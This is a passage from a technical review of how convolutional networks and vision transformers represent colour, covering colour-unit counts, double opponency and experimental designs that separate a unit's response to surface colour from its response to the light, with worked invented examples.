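Beyond the first layer, a unit's response to pixel colours is not linear, so a single direction describes it poorly. For these layers, Flachot and Gegenfurtner borrowed a method from research on animal vision and recorded each unit's activation for coloured discs on a grey background.

A unit's activation for coloured discs can be lower in later layers but higher relative to its activation for grey discs. Two published results that seem to conflict can therefore both be true. According to the abstract of the 2018 paper, units in the higher layers respond less to colour on average than units in earlier layers. Flachot writes that the last convolutional layer showed a remarkable increase in its response to coloured stimuli. The first result refers to the activation itself, and the second to its size relative to the activation for grey discs. In an invented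 example, an early unit has an activation of 10 for coloured discs and 8 for grey ones, and a late unit has 3 and 1. The response to coloured discs falls from 10 to 3, while the ratio of coloured to grey rises from 1.25 to 3.

The overall fall occurs because late units respond to complex features such as faces or parts of animals, and a plain disc contains hardly any of these. A low activation for a coloured disc is therefore weak evidence of how much the unit depends on colour when its preferred shape is present. The ratio is also unreliable, because dividing by a very small activation for grey can make a trivial difference look large.

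Deep units also combine colour with shape. Rafegas and Vanrell (2017), in *Color Representation in CNNs*, found the two strongly entangled in deeper layers, in units that respond to object parts, whole shapes or objects with their surroundings. *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks* reports that this entanglement grows from layer to layer. The entanglement was much weaker in networks with random weights but just as strong in networks trained on objects without their natural colours, so it did not depend on objects having typical colours. A hue preference measured with discs may therefore not hold for other shapes.

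### Recolouring the preferred image

Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021), in *Color for object recognition*, replaced the disc with an image suited to each unit. They studied AlexNet and two deeper networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have 13 and 16 convolutional layers. They searched the 1.2 million training images for the patch that activated each kernel most, then used k-means clustering to divide this patch into segments of similar colour. They changed the colour of one segment at a time, without changing the pattern of light and dark in the whole patch, and recorded the kernel's activation.

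The measurement can be written in terms of A(h, C), the activation when one segment has hue h and chroma C and the rest of the patch is unchanged. The preferred hue h* is the one that gives the highest activation at a given chroma, and the contribution of colour is

A(h*, C) − A(h, 0)

where the second term is the activation for the grey segment, for which hue has no meaning. A(h, C) plotted against h is the unit's hue tuning curve for that segment. Because the preferred shape is always present, a flat curve is good evidence that the colour of the segment doesn't matter to the unit.

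In all three networks, the response to colour peaked in the last convolutional layer, which was the fifth, thirteenth or sixteenth depending on the network. This supports the finding that the relative response to discs rises, and is evidence against the idea that deep layers simply discard colour. It does not strictly contradict Rafegas and colleagues' report that the share of colour-selective units falls, because a few units may depend more strongly on colour while many others are unaffected by it.

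Units in the first layer of the VGG networks mostly preferred a single hue across their whole receptive field. Deeper units had more varied preferences, with up to three hues, each in a particular segment of the field. A one-word label such as "yellow" would leave out most of what such a unit responds to. Some units preferred two hues in the same segment, usually opposite ones.

Units in early layers preferred a wide range of hues, while those in late layers mostly preferred hues along an axis from blue to orange. Flachot points out that this is almost the reverse of the macaque brain, where early cells prefer hues along two axes and later cells prefer a wider range.

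Most surprisingly, when Flachot and Gegenfurtner gave a segment a hue other than the preferred one, the activation was often lower than when they made the segment grey. The networks also recognised objects least well when the hue was about 90° from the original, and did worse with these images than with greyscale ones. The effect was strongest for images that highly activated colour-sensitive units. Recognition may have been better at 180° than at 90° because some units have two opposite preferred hues, so the opposite hue would activate them again.

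Rafegas and colleagues found that VGG-M's first answer was wrong for 27.5% of images in colour and 51.1% of the same images in greyscale. A wrong hue can do even more damage than no hue, which suggests that these networks use colour to identify objects and that hue affects them more than chroma. *The “super-importance of hue” in psychophysics, physiology, and AI* reports a similar imbalance between hue and chroma in several networks, including some that match images with text, but its result comes from readouts (simple linear classifiers trained on a network's internal activations), not single units.

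### Why counts of colour units differ

Published estimates of the share of colour units differ more than fourfold. In *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk classed 7.1% of the units in each layer of VGG-19 as colour units, with small variations. Flachot describes their figures as below 15% in every layer, and reports that Rafegas and Vanrell found an average of 32% in VGG-M in a 2018 study.

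Flachot attributes the difference mainly to the images. He says Engilberge and colleagues trained their networks on the PASCAL collection and a subset of ImageNet, while Rafegas and Vanrell used a network trained on the whole of ImageNet. The paper by Engilberge and colleagues doesn't support his claim about training. They analysed the popular VGG-19 and AlexNet networks, and used the two collections to verify their findings. The test images may still contribute to the difference. They included about 3,000 images of 20 kinds of object and 15,000 images of 15 kinds, such as planes, sheep, cars and chairs, few of which have a typical colour. The full ImageNet also has lemons, bananas and many species of birds, for which colour is more useful.

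The scores themselves differ even more. For each unit, Engilberge and colleagues averaged the activation over all the test images, in colour and in grey, and took the difference:

S = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ(colour) − (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ(grey)

In convolutional layers, aᵢ is an average over all positions in image i. A unit that responds strongly to one rare kind of yellow object has a small S, because most images don't contain the object. Gains and losses can also cancel, so S is 0 if colour raises a unit's activation by 2 for half the images and lowers it by 2 for the other half. Rafegas and Vanrell's index uses only the patches with the highest activations, so it detects rare preferences that an average over all images would hide.

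Engilberge and colleagues then called a unit colour sensitive if the absolute value of S was more than two standard deviations of S within its layer. This cut-off largely determines the share of units that count as colour sensitive. If the values of S follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 5% of them lie beyond two standard deviations. Doubling every unit's dependence on colour would also double the standard deviation, leaving the share unchanged. For any distribution centred on zero, the share can't exceed 25%. A figure of 7.1% in every layer is therefore close to what the method would give for almost any network. The cut-off identifies the units in a layer that depend on colour most, but it can't be used to measure how common colour selectivity is.

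The choice of index affects the measured share of colour-selective units, even within one network. Using the angle-based index on VGG-M, Rafegas and colleagues reported shares from 40% in the first layer to around 20% in the deepest, which works out to about 22% of all its convolutional units. The figure from the 2018 study of the same network was 32%.

The images used to find a unit's preferred hue can also produce false negatives. Engilberge and colleagues tested hue with 100 images, each filled with a single colour. Some units already identified as colour sensitive did not activate for any of them, presumably because the images contained no shapes or textures. A disc on a grey background has a coloured edge, and a recoloured photograph also contains the unit's preferred shape.

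### What these stimuli leave out about light

None of these methods changes the light in a scene. A disc on a grey background has a colour but no illuminant, and recolouring a segment changes only that segment's pixels. In a real scene, changing the light changes the appearance of everything it falls on, and repainting one surface also affects how nearby surfaces look.

The grey and yellowish surfaces from the first section can illustrate this. Suppose that a pale wall next to the object reflects 0.8 of the light in every band, and that the light reaching the wall is 90% direct light from the lamp and 10% light that has first struck the object. Ignoring further bounces, the camera would record the following long, middle and short values:

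| Change to the scene or picture | Object | Wall beside it |
|---|---|---|
| None: grey object, neutral light | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.76, 0.76, 0.76 |
| Yellowish paint on the object | 0.50, 0.45, 0.25 | 0.76, 0.76, 0.74 |
| Yellowish light on the scene | 0.50, 0.45, 0.25 | 0.76, 0.68, 0.38 |
| Only the object's pixels recoloured | 0.50, 0.45, 0.25 | 0.76, 0.76, 0.76 |

In the last three rows, the object has the same pixel values and only the wall differs. Recolouring comes close to a change of paint, but it leaves out the faint yellow tint on the wall. On a glossy object, it would also tint the highlights, whereas real repainting would leave them the colour of the lamp. Nothing in the recoloured picture corresponds to yellowish light. A unit that clearly prefers yellow in this test could be responding to image colour or surface colour, and the test doesn't distinguish between them.

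Some researchers imitate a change of light by recolouring the whole photograph. Zini and colleagues choose the colour of a black body at a temperature between 3,000 and 15,000 K, then multiply every pixel's red, green and blue channels by the corresponding values of that colour. This assumes that the original light was white. A von Kries correction undoes the change exactly, as it does with RGB rendering. A classifier based on a network trained with such changes had stable accuracy from 4,000 to 14,000 K. However, this result describes the output of the whole system under the same kind of change used in training. It does not show how the system's units would respond to real light with shadows and reflections between surfaces.

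### CLIP, self-supervised networks and vision transformers

Later networks differ from AlexNet and the VGG networks in both training and structure. Zini and colleagues worked with self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels. A common method is to make two altered copies of an image and train the network to represent both in the same way. If the alterations include random changes of hue, the network learns to ignore colour, including surface colour, so the training method can directly cause low colour selectivity.

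*Color in Visual-Language Models* (Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell, 2025) applied the greyscale index to CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. The researchers used a version with a convolutional image encoder, so its units are comparable with those of the older networks. Selectivity was "a bit lower" than in object-recognition networks. They suggest that learning to read had turned some colour units into pattern units, but this assumes that OpenAI first trained the encoder on ImageNet, which is doubtful. The preferred hues of CLIP's units closely matched the distribution of hues in ImageNet (r = 0.965). This match is hard to interpret because the researchers also took the preferred patches from ImageNet, and common hues have more chances to appear among them.

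CLIP adds a new ambiguity to colour labels, because a unit may respond to the written name of a colour. Arias and colleagues made 495,000 images of colour names in letters of another colour, on a background of a third colour. For each unit they took the images with the highest activations and calculated the share of the total activation that came from images with colour label c:

f_c = (Σ of activations for images with label c) / (Σ of activations for all the selected images)

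They applied this measure separately to the colour of the letters, the colour of the background and the word itself. Some units responded to a colour wherever it appeared, and others to one colour word in letters of any colour. A smaller group responded to a colour in all three forms. Units that responded to colour words were more common in deeper layers. A "yellow" unit in CLIP might therefore need testing with the word "yellow" in blue letters before it is tested with yellow paint and yellow light.

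What counts as a unit is less clear in a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches, represents each patch as a long list of numbers, and repeatedly exchanges information between patches. *IRIS* (2026) notes this problem and compares several definitions, including a single number in a patch's list and a neuron in the small networks that process each patch between exchanges. It measures selectivity for the orientation of lines, not colour, but the choice of definition could also affect a count of colour units, because information about colour may be spread over many numbers in the list.

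Bahador (2025), in *Vision Transformers Exhibit Human-Like Biases*, trained a transformer to estimate the angle of coloured lines and found a larger average error for blue lines (38°) than for orange ones (27°). These are errors in the network's output, not activations of units, so they don't directly measure how selective any unit is for colour. The other image sets in the study had white lines, which suggests a dark background. If so, the blue lines may have been harder to detect.

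Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, compared eleven transformers with a model of how people name colours, based on a survey of 2,496 participants. They showed each network 330 Munsell chips, both as flat patches and as shaded spheres. For every pair of chips they calculated how differently the network represented the two and how differently people would name them, and then correlated the two sets of differences. A score of 1 would mean that the network and the naming model ranked all the pairs in the same order. Five of the networks scored as follows:

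| Network | Training task | Flat patches | Shaded spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-large | Reconstruct hidden parts of an image | 0.665 | 0.673 |
| DINOv2-base | Match altered views, without labels | 0.524 | 0.576 |
| CLIP-B | Match images with captions | 0.400 | 0.563 |
| SigLIP-L | Match images with captions | 0.506 | 0.476 |
| ViT-L | Name objects | 0.510 | 0.457 |

CLIP-B scored well below ViT-L on flat patches but well above it on spheres with the same surface colours. Shading alone reversed the order of the two networks, so the problem with flat stimuli remains in newer models. Igali and Shamoi did not vary the light, and they scored each network's whole output rather than its units.

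Igali and Shamoi also followed the scores through the layers. In networks trained with captions, agreement with human naming started high and declined steadily with depth, while in the two MAE networks it stayed high through the last layer. The networks differ in training data and size as well as task, so Igali and Shamoi do not claim that the task caused the difference. A plausible reason is that the MAE networks must retain colour information to reconstruct the hidden part of an image.

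## Colour-opponent units and why colour edges resist changes of light

When the light turns yellowish, a unit that prefers yellow in a recoloured photograph is more likely to keep a steady activation if it compares the colours of neighbouring areas than if it measures the colour of one area. A change of light alters all the colours in a scene in a similar way, so the differences between them change less than the colours themselves.

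### Single and double opponency

A single-opponent unit is excited by one colour and inhibited by the opposite colour over the same area of the image. For example, it might add the L signal and subtract the M signal over its whole receptive field. A double-opponent unit has opposite colour preferences in adjacent areas. It might add L and subtract M in the centre, and do the reverse in the surround. A uniform colour then has opposite effects in the two areas, which cancel if the weights are balanced. An edge between two colours activates the unit strongly when each colour falls on the area that prefers it.

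*Normative theory of visual receptive fields* gives a formula for a receptive field of this kind in an RGB image. The first step combines the channels into a red–green signal u and a yellow–blue signal v:

u = ½R − ½G

v = ½R + ½G − B

The second step applies a Laplacian-of-Gaussian filter to each signal. The filter's weights have one sign in the centre and the opposite sign in the surround, and they sum to zero, so a uniform colour gives a result of zero.

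Monkeys have neurons like this in V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. In *Spatiochromatic integration by double opponent neurons in macaque V1*, De and Horwitz (2018) found some that preferred blue–yellow edges and others that preferred red–green ones. When the researchers stimulated separate parts of each receptive field, alone and together, almost all the blue–yellow neurons, but only some of the red–green ones, responded to a weighted sum of the colour signals, as a linear filter does.

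### Excitation, inhibition and the baseline

Many neurons fire occasionally without any stimulus, and physiologists measure excitation and inhibition relative to this background rate. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (Harris, Mihai and Hare, 2020) used a network unit's response to a black image as the equivalent baseline.

They then filled the image with a single fully saturated colour and changed its hue in one-degree steps around the hue circle. If some hues raised a unit's response above the baseline and others lowered it below, they classed the unit as hue opponent. A unit was non-opponent if its response changed in only one direction, and unresponsive if it never changed. They tested for spatial opponency in the same way, using black-and-white gratings (striped patterns) with many orientations, stripe widths and positions. A unit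 that was opponent in both tests counted as double opponent.

Rectification, the step that sets negative totals to zero, can hide inhibition. Suppose a unit's total before rectification is 0 for black, 0.3 for red and −0.2 for green. Its activations are 0, 0.3 and 0, so it seems non-opponent. If the network adds a constant of 0.25 to the total, the activations become 0.25, 0.55 and 0.05, and the unit now counts as opponent with the same weights. Recording the total before rectification avoids the problem. Harris and colleagues did this to find the hue that inhibited each unit most, although their three classes appear to depend on activations after rectification.

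The black baseline matters too. Fully saturated yellow has red, green and blue values of (1, 1, 0) and blue has (0, 0, 1), so a unit that adds up the three channels has a total of 2 for yellow, 1 for blue and 1.5 for mid-grey. Both colours raise this unit's response above a black baseline, but with a grey baseline yellow would raise it and blue would lower it, so the unit would wrongly appear to be opponent. A researcher who prefers a grey baseline therefore has to match the colours to it in brightness.

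Calling a unit opponent requires evidence that some colour inhibits it, and two opposite preferred hues do not provide that evidence. In 2018, Rafegas and Vanrell called units with two such hues double opponent, but Harris and colleagues object that both hues may excite the unit.

### Why the difference across an edge is stable

Suppose that a change of light multiplies every L signal in the scene by a and every M signal by b, as the von Kries correction assumes. A simple model of a single-opponent unit takes the logarithm of the ratio of L to M in one area, the centre c. After the change of light, its response is

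ln(aL_c / bM_c) = ln(L_c / M_c) + ln(a / b)

so the light shifts the response by ln(a/b), whatever the surface. A double-opponent unit subtracts the same quantity for the surround s:

D = ln(L_c / M_c) − ln(L_s / M_s)

The change of light adds ln(a/b) to both terms, and the subtraction removes it.

For example, suppose a reddish centre has L = 0.6 and M = 0.4 and its grey surround has L = M = 0.5. A new light multiplies L by 1.2 and M by 0.9. The centre's signals become 0.72 and 0.36, and the surround's become 0.60 and 0.45. The centre's log ratio of L to M rises from 0.41 to 0.69, but the difference between the log ratios of centre and surround remains 0.41.

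Network filters subtract the signals themselves and not their logarithms. The double-opponent response is then (L_c − M_c) − (L_s − M_s), and the change of light turns it into

a(L_c − L_s) − b(M_c − M_s)

In the example, the linear response rises only from 0.20 to 0.21, so it is almost as stable as the logarithmic one. But this is because the two areas are about equally bright. If the centre is white (L = M = 0.8) and the surround grey (L = M = 0.4), there is no colour edge, and the linear response is 0 under neutral light. Under the new light it is 0.12, more than half as large as the response to the reddish centre. Doubling the brightness of the light also doubles the linear response but leaves the logarithmic one unchanged.

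| Model of the unit | Reddish on grey, old light | Reddish on grey, new light | White on grey, old light | White on grey, new light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre only, linear | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Centre minus surround, linear | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Centre only, logarithmic | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Centre minus surround, logarithmic | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Centre minus surround, linear after the sRGB tone curve | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

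The last row treats L and M as the red and green channels of an ordinary image file. The file's tone curve compresses high values roughly as a logarithm does, which brings the linear unit closer to the ideal. As a share of the response to the reddish centre, the false response to the white centre falls from 60% to about 22%.

A stable response of this kind depends on how a surface's colour differs from its neighbour's, not on the surface colour itself, so a yellow object on an equally yellow wall would produce no response. It also contains no information about the overall colour of the scene.

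### When the cancellation fails

The derivation assumes that the same light falls on both sides of the edge, which is often false at the border of a shadow. If the shadow only dims the light, a and b fall by the same proportion and the logarithmic response is still zero. But outdoors, sunlight is yellowish and the light in the shade comes mostly from the blue sky. Suppose that a plain grey wall is lit by the light with multipliers of 1.2 and 0.9 in the unit's centre and by neutral light in its surround. The logarithmic double-opponent response is then 0.29, compared with 0.41 for the reddish paint, although the wall's paint is the same throughout. Lighting two parts of the wall with lamps of different colours has the same effect.

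Light that bounces between surfaces causes a milder version of this. A wall next to a red object receives some reddish light, which weakens with distance, so the multipliers vary gradually over the wall. Adjacent points receive nearly the same mixture of light, so small receptive fields are less affected than large ones.

Even under a uniform light, multiplying each channel by a constant only approximates the effect of a change of light. *Misidentifying illuminant changes in natural scenes due to failures in relational colour constancy* (Nascimento and Foster, 2023) reports that the ratio of cone signals between two points in natural scenes changes by about 4% on average, even for large changes of light. Ratios of opponent combinations of cone signals are also stable. However, in about a quarter of the 50 scenes analysed in *Colour constancy failures expected in colourful environments* (Foster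 and Reeves, 2022), 5% of the changes in ratio were larger than 10%. Morimoto adds the condition that lights and surfaces must have broad, smooth spectra.

People seem to rely on these ratios when they judge whether the light has changed. Nascimento and Foster showed five observers two copies of a natural scene side by side, changed the light on both, and then altered one copy so that its ratios stayed exactly the same, which no real change of light would do. The observers had to pick the copy in which only the light had changed. When the real change of light altered the ratios by about 4% or more on average, they wrongly picked the altered copy about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Errors tended to be most common in scenes with reddish surfaces. All the simulated lights were uniform across the scene, so the experiment did not include errors caused by shadows.

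In ordinary image files, clipping distorts the ratio between the two sides of an edge more than the tone curve does. If the red values on the two sides are 0.90 and 0.75, their ratio is 1.2. A light that multiplies red by 1.2 should raise them to 1.08 and 0.90, but the file cannot store values above 1, so the first is stored as 1 and the ratio drops to 1.11.

### Opponent units in trained networks

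Flachot and Gegenfurtner used recoloured segments of each unit's preferred photograph to show that double-opponent units emerge gradually in networks trained to recognise objects. Colour units in the first layer of the VGG networks were mostly single opponent, but by the fourth layer of VGG-16 most were double opponent. AlexNet, however, already had a large proportion of double-opponent units in its first layer.

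Filter size appears to explain the difference, because a double-opponent unit must cover two differently coloured areas. Flachot writes that double opponency appeared once the kernels covered about 10 pixels. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide, while those of the VGG networks are only 3 pixels wide and need several layers to cover a similar area, with the receptive field reaching 14 pixels in the fourth layer. The comparison includes only three networks of two basic designs, so other differences between them could also contribute.

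The units activate less for segments in the wrong hue than for grey ones. Because grey can serve as a baseline, this is also some evidence of inhibition.

Harris, Mihai and Hare (2019), in *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks*, asked whether a network's structure could produce opponency. They used a design called Retina-Net, in which the first two convolutional layers stand in for the retina and the later ones for the visual areas of the brain. The second layer is a bottleneck with 1 to 32 channels, and the other convolutional layers have 32 channels each. The filters are 9 pixels wide. The networks learned to sort CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, into ten classes.

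With a narrow bottleneck, almost all units in the second layer were both hue opponent and spatially opponent. Units in the third layer were mostly non-opponent, and opponency returned in the fourth. With a wide bottleneck, these differences between layers largely disappeared. The 2020 paper by Harris and colleagues added many controls and brought the total to 2,490 trained networks. Randomly shuffling the colour channels of the training images removed most of the hue opponency but not the spatial opponency. Networks trained to read house numbers, a task in which colour matters little, also had few hue-opponent units. Hue opponency therefore depends on whether colour is consistently useful for the task.

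The effect was weaker on larger photographs. In networks trained on ImageNet, opponency increased only with the tightest bottlenecks and fell quickly as the bottlenecks widened. Those networks were only 5% to 20% accurate, so they are a poor guide to networks that perform well.

Flachot criticises the test of spatial opponency because its gratings had no colour. A unit that responds to an edge between red and green of equal brightness, but not to an edge between black and white, would fail the test. The hue test uses uniform colours, to which a perfectly balanced double-opponent unit does not respond, so the clearest examples of double opponency would count as unresponsive.

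The procedure can also classify units as opponent when they barely depend on colour. Harris and colleagues allowed no margin around the baseline, so a unit qualified if its response changed even slightly in each direction. Suppose a black-and-white edge filter works directly on the pixels, and its weights in each colour channel add up to almost zero, with small random errors. The three errors will have different signs in three cases out of four, and the filter would then count as hue opponent unless rectification hides the inhibition. It would also pass the grating test easily and so count as double opponent. In the one network for which Harris and colleagues describe individual units, three of the four bottleneck units were double opponent by their test, and all three looked like greyscale edge filters in pictures of their receptive fields.

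This remains possible even though networks with random starting weights had no opponent units. If such a network starts without added constants, as is common, its activation for black is zero, and no colour can lower it further. When Harris and colleagues drew random weights with the mean and variance of a trained network's filters, they found some opponent units, although not the same pattern across layers. Their results are good evidence that a bottleneck changes how units process colour, but the share of units that would resist a change of light is much less certain. A score for the strength of inhibition would be more useful than a yes-or-no class.

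### Comparison with neurons in primates

Double-opponent neurons in monkeys often respond to patterns of brightness too. *The physiology and psychophysics of the color-form relationship* describes V1 neurons that responded almost equally well to coloured patterns and to patterns of light and dark. The same research group later renamed them double-opponent neurons and found that they made up 30% of the V1 population. Many of these neurons would probably pass a test with black-and-white gratings, so Harris and colleagues' test is reasonable but incomplete. A test with coloured gratings would help separate single-opponent from double-opponent units. Single-opponent neurons in V1 respond best to coarse colour patterns, with less than half a cycle per degree of visual angle, according to *Cortical Double-Opponent Cells in Color Perception*.

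The preferred hues differ more, because their range widens along the macaque's visual pathway but narrows towards the blue–orange axis in AlexNet and the VGG networks. Flachot traces the widening through recordings from three stages. Cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus, a part of the thalamus that passes signals from the eye to V1, prefer hues along two axes. Cells in V1 have more varied preferences, and cells in V2, the next cortical area, have no preferred axis.

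Some other networks do not show this narrowing. Harris and colleagues found that training tended to broaden the range of preferred hues in deeper layers, from hues near the extremes of the RGB channels to more specific ones. In the network Rafegas and Vanrell studied, units beyond the first layer also sampled hue more widely. These results may be compatible with the narrowing, because Harris and colleagues used shallow networks and the change Rafegas and Vanrell reported occurs early. Flachot and Gegenfurtner observed the narrowing over as many as 16 layers, and with photographs instead of uniform colours.

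The blue–orange axis runs roughly parallel to the daylight locus, so ordinary changes in daylight shift image colours in the direction that late units distinguish best. Warm light could therefore easily change the activation of a late unit that responds to the colour of only one area. A unit that compares the colours of different areas would be less affected.

### Testing with edges of paint and edges of light

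Rendered scenes could measure this protection directly. The simplest scene is a matte wall that fills the unit's receptive field. A paint edge is a patch of different reflectance on the wall under a single lamp. A light edge is a spotlight with a sharp border on a wall of uniform paint. The researcher renders both, then changes the colour of the main lamp and records each unit's total before rectification. For the numbers used earlier, the logarithmic model predicts these responses:

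| Scene | Single-opponent unit | Double-opponent unit |
|---|---|---|
| Grey wall, neutral light | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Grey wall, reddish light everywhere | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Reddish patch in the centre, neutral light | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Reddish patch in the centre, reddish light everywhere | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Grey wall, reddish spotlight on the centre only | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Changing the light evenly across the scene shifts the single-opponent response but not the double-opponent response. The spotlight in the last row multiplies L by 1.2 and M by 0.8, which gives the centre the same signals as the reddish patch under neutral light. Both types of unit respond to the spotlight as they do to the patch, because the pixels in their receptive fields are identical in the two cases. A double-opponent unit can therefore respond to the edge of a light as it would to the edge of a surface.

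A unit with a larger receptive field could better distinguish the border of a spotlight from a painted border. Where a spotlight's border crosses several paints, it changes the L and M signals of each paint by the same factors, which a painted border would do only by coincidence. A second set of scenes could include such crossings to test whether any deeper unit responds to only one kind of edge.

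Neither Flachot and Gegenfurtner nor Harris and colleagues ran a test of this kind. Their experiments with discs, gratings, uniform colours and recoloured photographs show that trained networks contain opponent units, but that these units stay stable when the light changes is still only predicted from the arithmetic.

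## Separating a unit's response to the surface from its response to the light

A researcher can test whether a trained unit is as stable as the arithmetic predicts by rendering every surface in a set under each of several lights and recording the unit's activation each time. This crossed design lets the researcher calculate how much of the variation in activation comes from the surfaces, how much from the lights and how much from particular combinations of the two.

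### Dividing up the activation

An object's shape, pose and position in the image also affect the activation. The researcher varies these nuisance factors and averages over them so that the result does not depend on one shape in one place. It is best to use the same shapes, poses and positions for every combination of surface and light, so that none gets a more favourable set by chance.

If aᵢⱼ is the average activation for surface i under light j, then

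aᵢⱼ = mean + surfaceᵢ + lightⱼ + interactionᵢⱼ

The mean covers all the combinations. The surface effect is the average for surface i across all the lights, minus the mean, and the light effect is the average for light j across all the surfaces, minus the mean. The interaction is whatever remains. It is large, for example, if a unit responds to yellow paint only in yellow light. Because every surface appears equally often under every light, the variances add up:

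var(a) = var(surface) + var(light) + var(interaction)

Each factor's share is its own variance divided by var(a).

The main Giessen set has only one image per combination of surface and light, and the shape differs each time, so the interaction between surface and light is mixed up with the effects of shape and position. The set would still give good estimates of a unit's separate surface and light effects. The Giessen test set has ten images per combination, which would allow a better estimate of the interaction, though for only four lights.

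### Two units, two surfaces and two lights

The following two invented units both prefer yellow:

| Surface and light | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow surface, yellow light | 9 | 9 |
| Yellow surface, neutral light | 8 | 5 |
| Grey surface, yellow light | 2 | 5 |
| Grey surface, neutral light | 1 | 1 |

Both units have a mean activation of 5. Unit A averages 8.5 for the yellow surface and 1.5 for the grey one, so its surface effects are +3.5 and −3.5. It averages 5.5 in yellow light and 4.5 in neutral light, so its light effects are +0.5 and −0.5. Adding these effects to the mean gives all four activations exactly, so the interaction is zero. The variances are 3.5² = 12.25 for the surface and 0.5² = 0.25 for the light, so the surface accounts for 98% of the total variance and the light for 2%.

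Unit B's surface effects and light effects are both +2 and −2, so each has a 50% share. A unit that follows image colour would give this result, because yellow paint and yellow light make the pixels yellower by the same amount.

### Matching the image colour

The decisive comparison is between the two middle rows of the table. If the paints and lights are those of the example in the first section, the grey surface in yellow light and the yellow surface in neutral light have the same pixel values. Unit B has an activation of 5 for both, while unit A has activations of 2 and 8 respectively. Since the object's pixels are the same in both images, the difference in unit A's activation must come from the surroundings, such as a wall that looks yellowish in one image and neutral in the other.

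A unit whose receptive field lies wholly within the object therefore cannot separate the two images. If one seems to, the likely cause is a fault in the images, such as uneven grain or clipped pixels.

The sign of the difference also shows whether a unit responds more to the yellow surface or to the yellow light. The activation for the yellow surface in neutral light minus the activation for the grey surface in yellow light is +6 for unit A and 0 for unit B. It would be −8 for a unit that followed only the light, with an activation of 9 in yellow light and 1 in neutral light.

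A double-opponent unit, which responds to colour edges, can also produce a positive difference, so this result does not prove that a unit follows surface colour. Yellow paint on a grey wall makes a colour edge in neutral light, while grey paint on the same wall makes none in any uniform light. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues list this kind of local comparison as one of three main mechanisms of human colour constancy. The researcher can distinguish the two kinds of unit by repainting the wall yellow. A unit that responds to the edge then loses its response to the yellow object, while a unit that follows surface colour keeps it. The scene needs some other surfaces for this test, or nothing in it would distinguish yellow paint everywhere from yellow light.

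### Shares depend on the choice of surfaces and lights

A high surface share on its own is weak evidence of constancy. Suppose a unit adds the yellowness due to the paint and the yellowness due to the light, as unit B does, and the surfaces in the set vary three times as widely as the lights. The variances are in a ratio of 9 to 1, so the unit gets a surface share of 90% even though it responds only to image colour. Applying the same calculation to the object's pixel values gives a useful baseline. Only a unit whose surface share is clearly above that of the pixels is a candidate for constancy, which the matched comparison can then test.

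Interactions also need careful interpretation, because the light and the reflectance multiply. With the paints and lights from the first section, the grey surface's blue pixel value falls from 0.50 in neutral light to 0.25 in yellow light, and the yellow surface's falls from 0.25 to 0.125. A unit that measured only this channel would have shares of about 47% for the surface, 47% for the light and 5% for the interaction. Taking logarithms would remove the interaction, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

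Rectification can produce a much larger interaction. If a unit has an activation of 4 for the yellow surface in yellow light and 0 for the other three combinations, the surface, light and interaction shares are each one third. The unit could have a high threshold for yellow pixels, so a large interaction does not mean that it does anything sophisticated with the light.

### Tuning to the light

An illumination tuning curve plots a unit's activation against one property of the light while the surfaces stay the same. A researcher can vary the light's colour at constant brightness, either by changing the lamp's hue in steps around a circle or by moving it along the daylight locus. Multiplying the whole spectrum by a series of constants varies the intensity, and moving the lamp over a half-sphere around the object varies the direction. In a crossed design, the curve is the set of light effects,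 averaged over many surfaces.

Such a curve can't show by itself that a unit follows the light. Unit B's activation rises by 4 on both surfaces when the light turns yellow, so its curve would have a clear peak at yellow even though the unit follows image colour. A negative difference in the matched comparison would be evidence that a unit is tuned to the light itself. The same method works for intensity, because paint of reflectance 0.2 under a lamp of power 2 has the same pixel values as paint of reflectance 0.4 under a lamp of power 1.

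Light direction is harder to match with paint, since moving the lamp changes the whole pattern of shading. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning* (2025) describes controls for V4, an area in the middle of the macaque's visual pathway. The object, camera, material and background stay fixed while a point light moves around the object in 60° steps, skipping one position behind it. Flat versions of these images have the same outline and average luminance but no shading. A unit that prefers one light direction and also prefers the matching flat shape is probably responding to brightness.

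Elumalai, Bashiri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pixels*, measured how a single unit's response changed with the direction of the light. Their network predicts the responses of neurons in V4, and each output unit stands for one neuron. They found a unit's preferred object by deforming a 3D mesh step by step to raise the predicted response, with penalties to keep the surface regular. They then fixed the shape of unit 521's preferred object and moved a point light over a half-dome. The unit responded most to light from nearly straight ahead, with a preference for the upper right. The object's curved shape was visible under almost all the lights, but only certain patterns of shading gave a high response.

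This is a real illumination tuning curve, but Elumalai and colleagues, who call the work a proof of concept, did not vary the surface colour. They varied only the pose and the light, one at a time, with everything else fixed. The unit may therefore be responding to a pattern of light and dark in the image that paint could also produce.

### What a layer carries and what one unit responds to

A researcher can also test whether a whole layer contains information about the light. A readout, which is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, can estimate, for example, where the light falls between blue and yellow. The researcher fits the weights on some scenes and measures the error on others. Flachot and colleagues used readouts for surface colour in their own network.

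A readout can succeed even if no single unit follows the property it recovers. Suppose that a layer contains unit B and another unit, C, which prefers yellow surfaces but neutral light:

| Surface and light | Unit B | Unit C | B + C | B − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow surface, yellow light | 9 | 5 | 14 | 4 |
| Yellow surface, neutral light | 5 | 9 | 14 | −4 |
| Grey surface, yellow light | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
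| Grey surface, neutral light | 1 | 5 | 6 | −4 |

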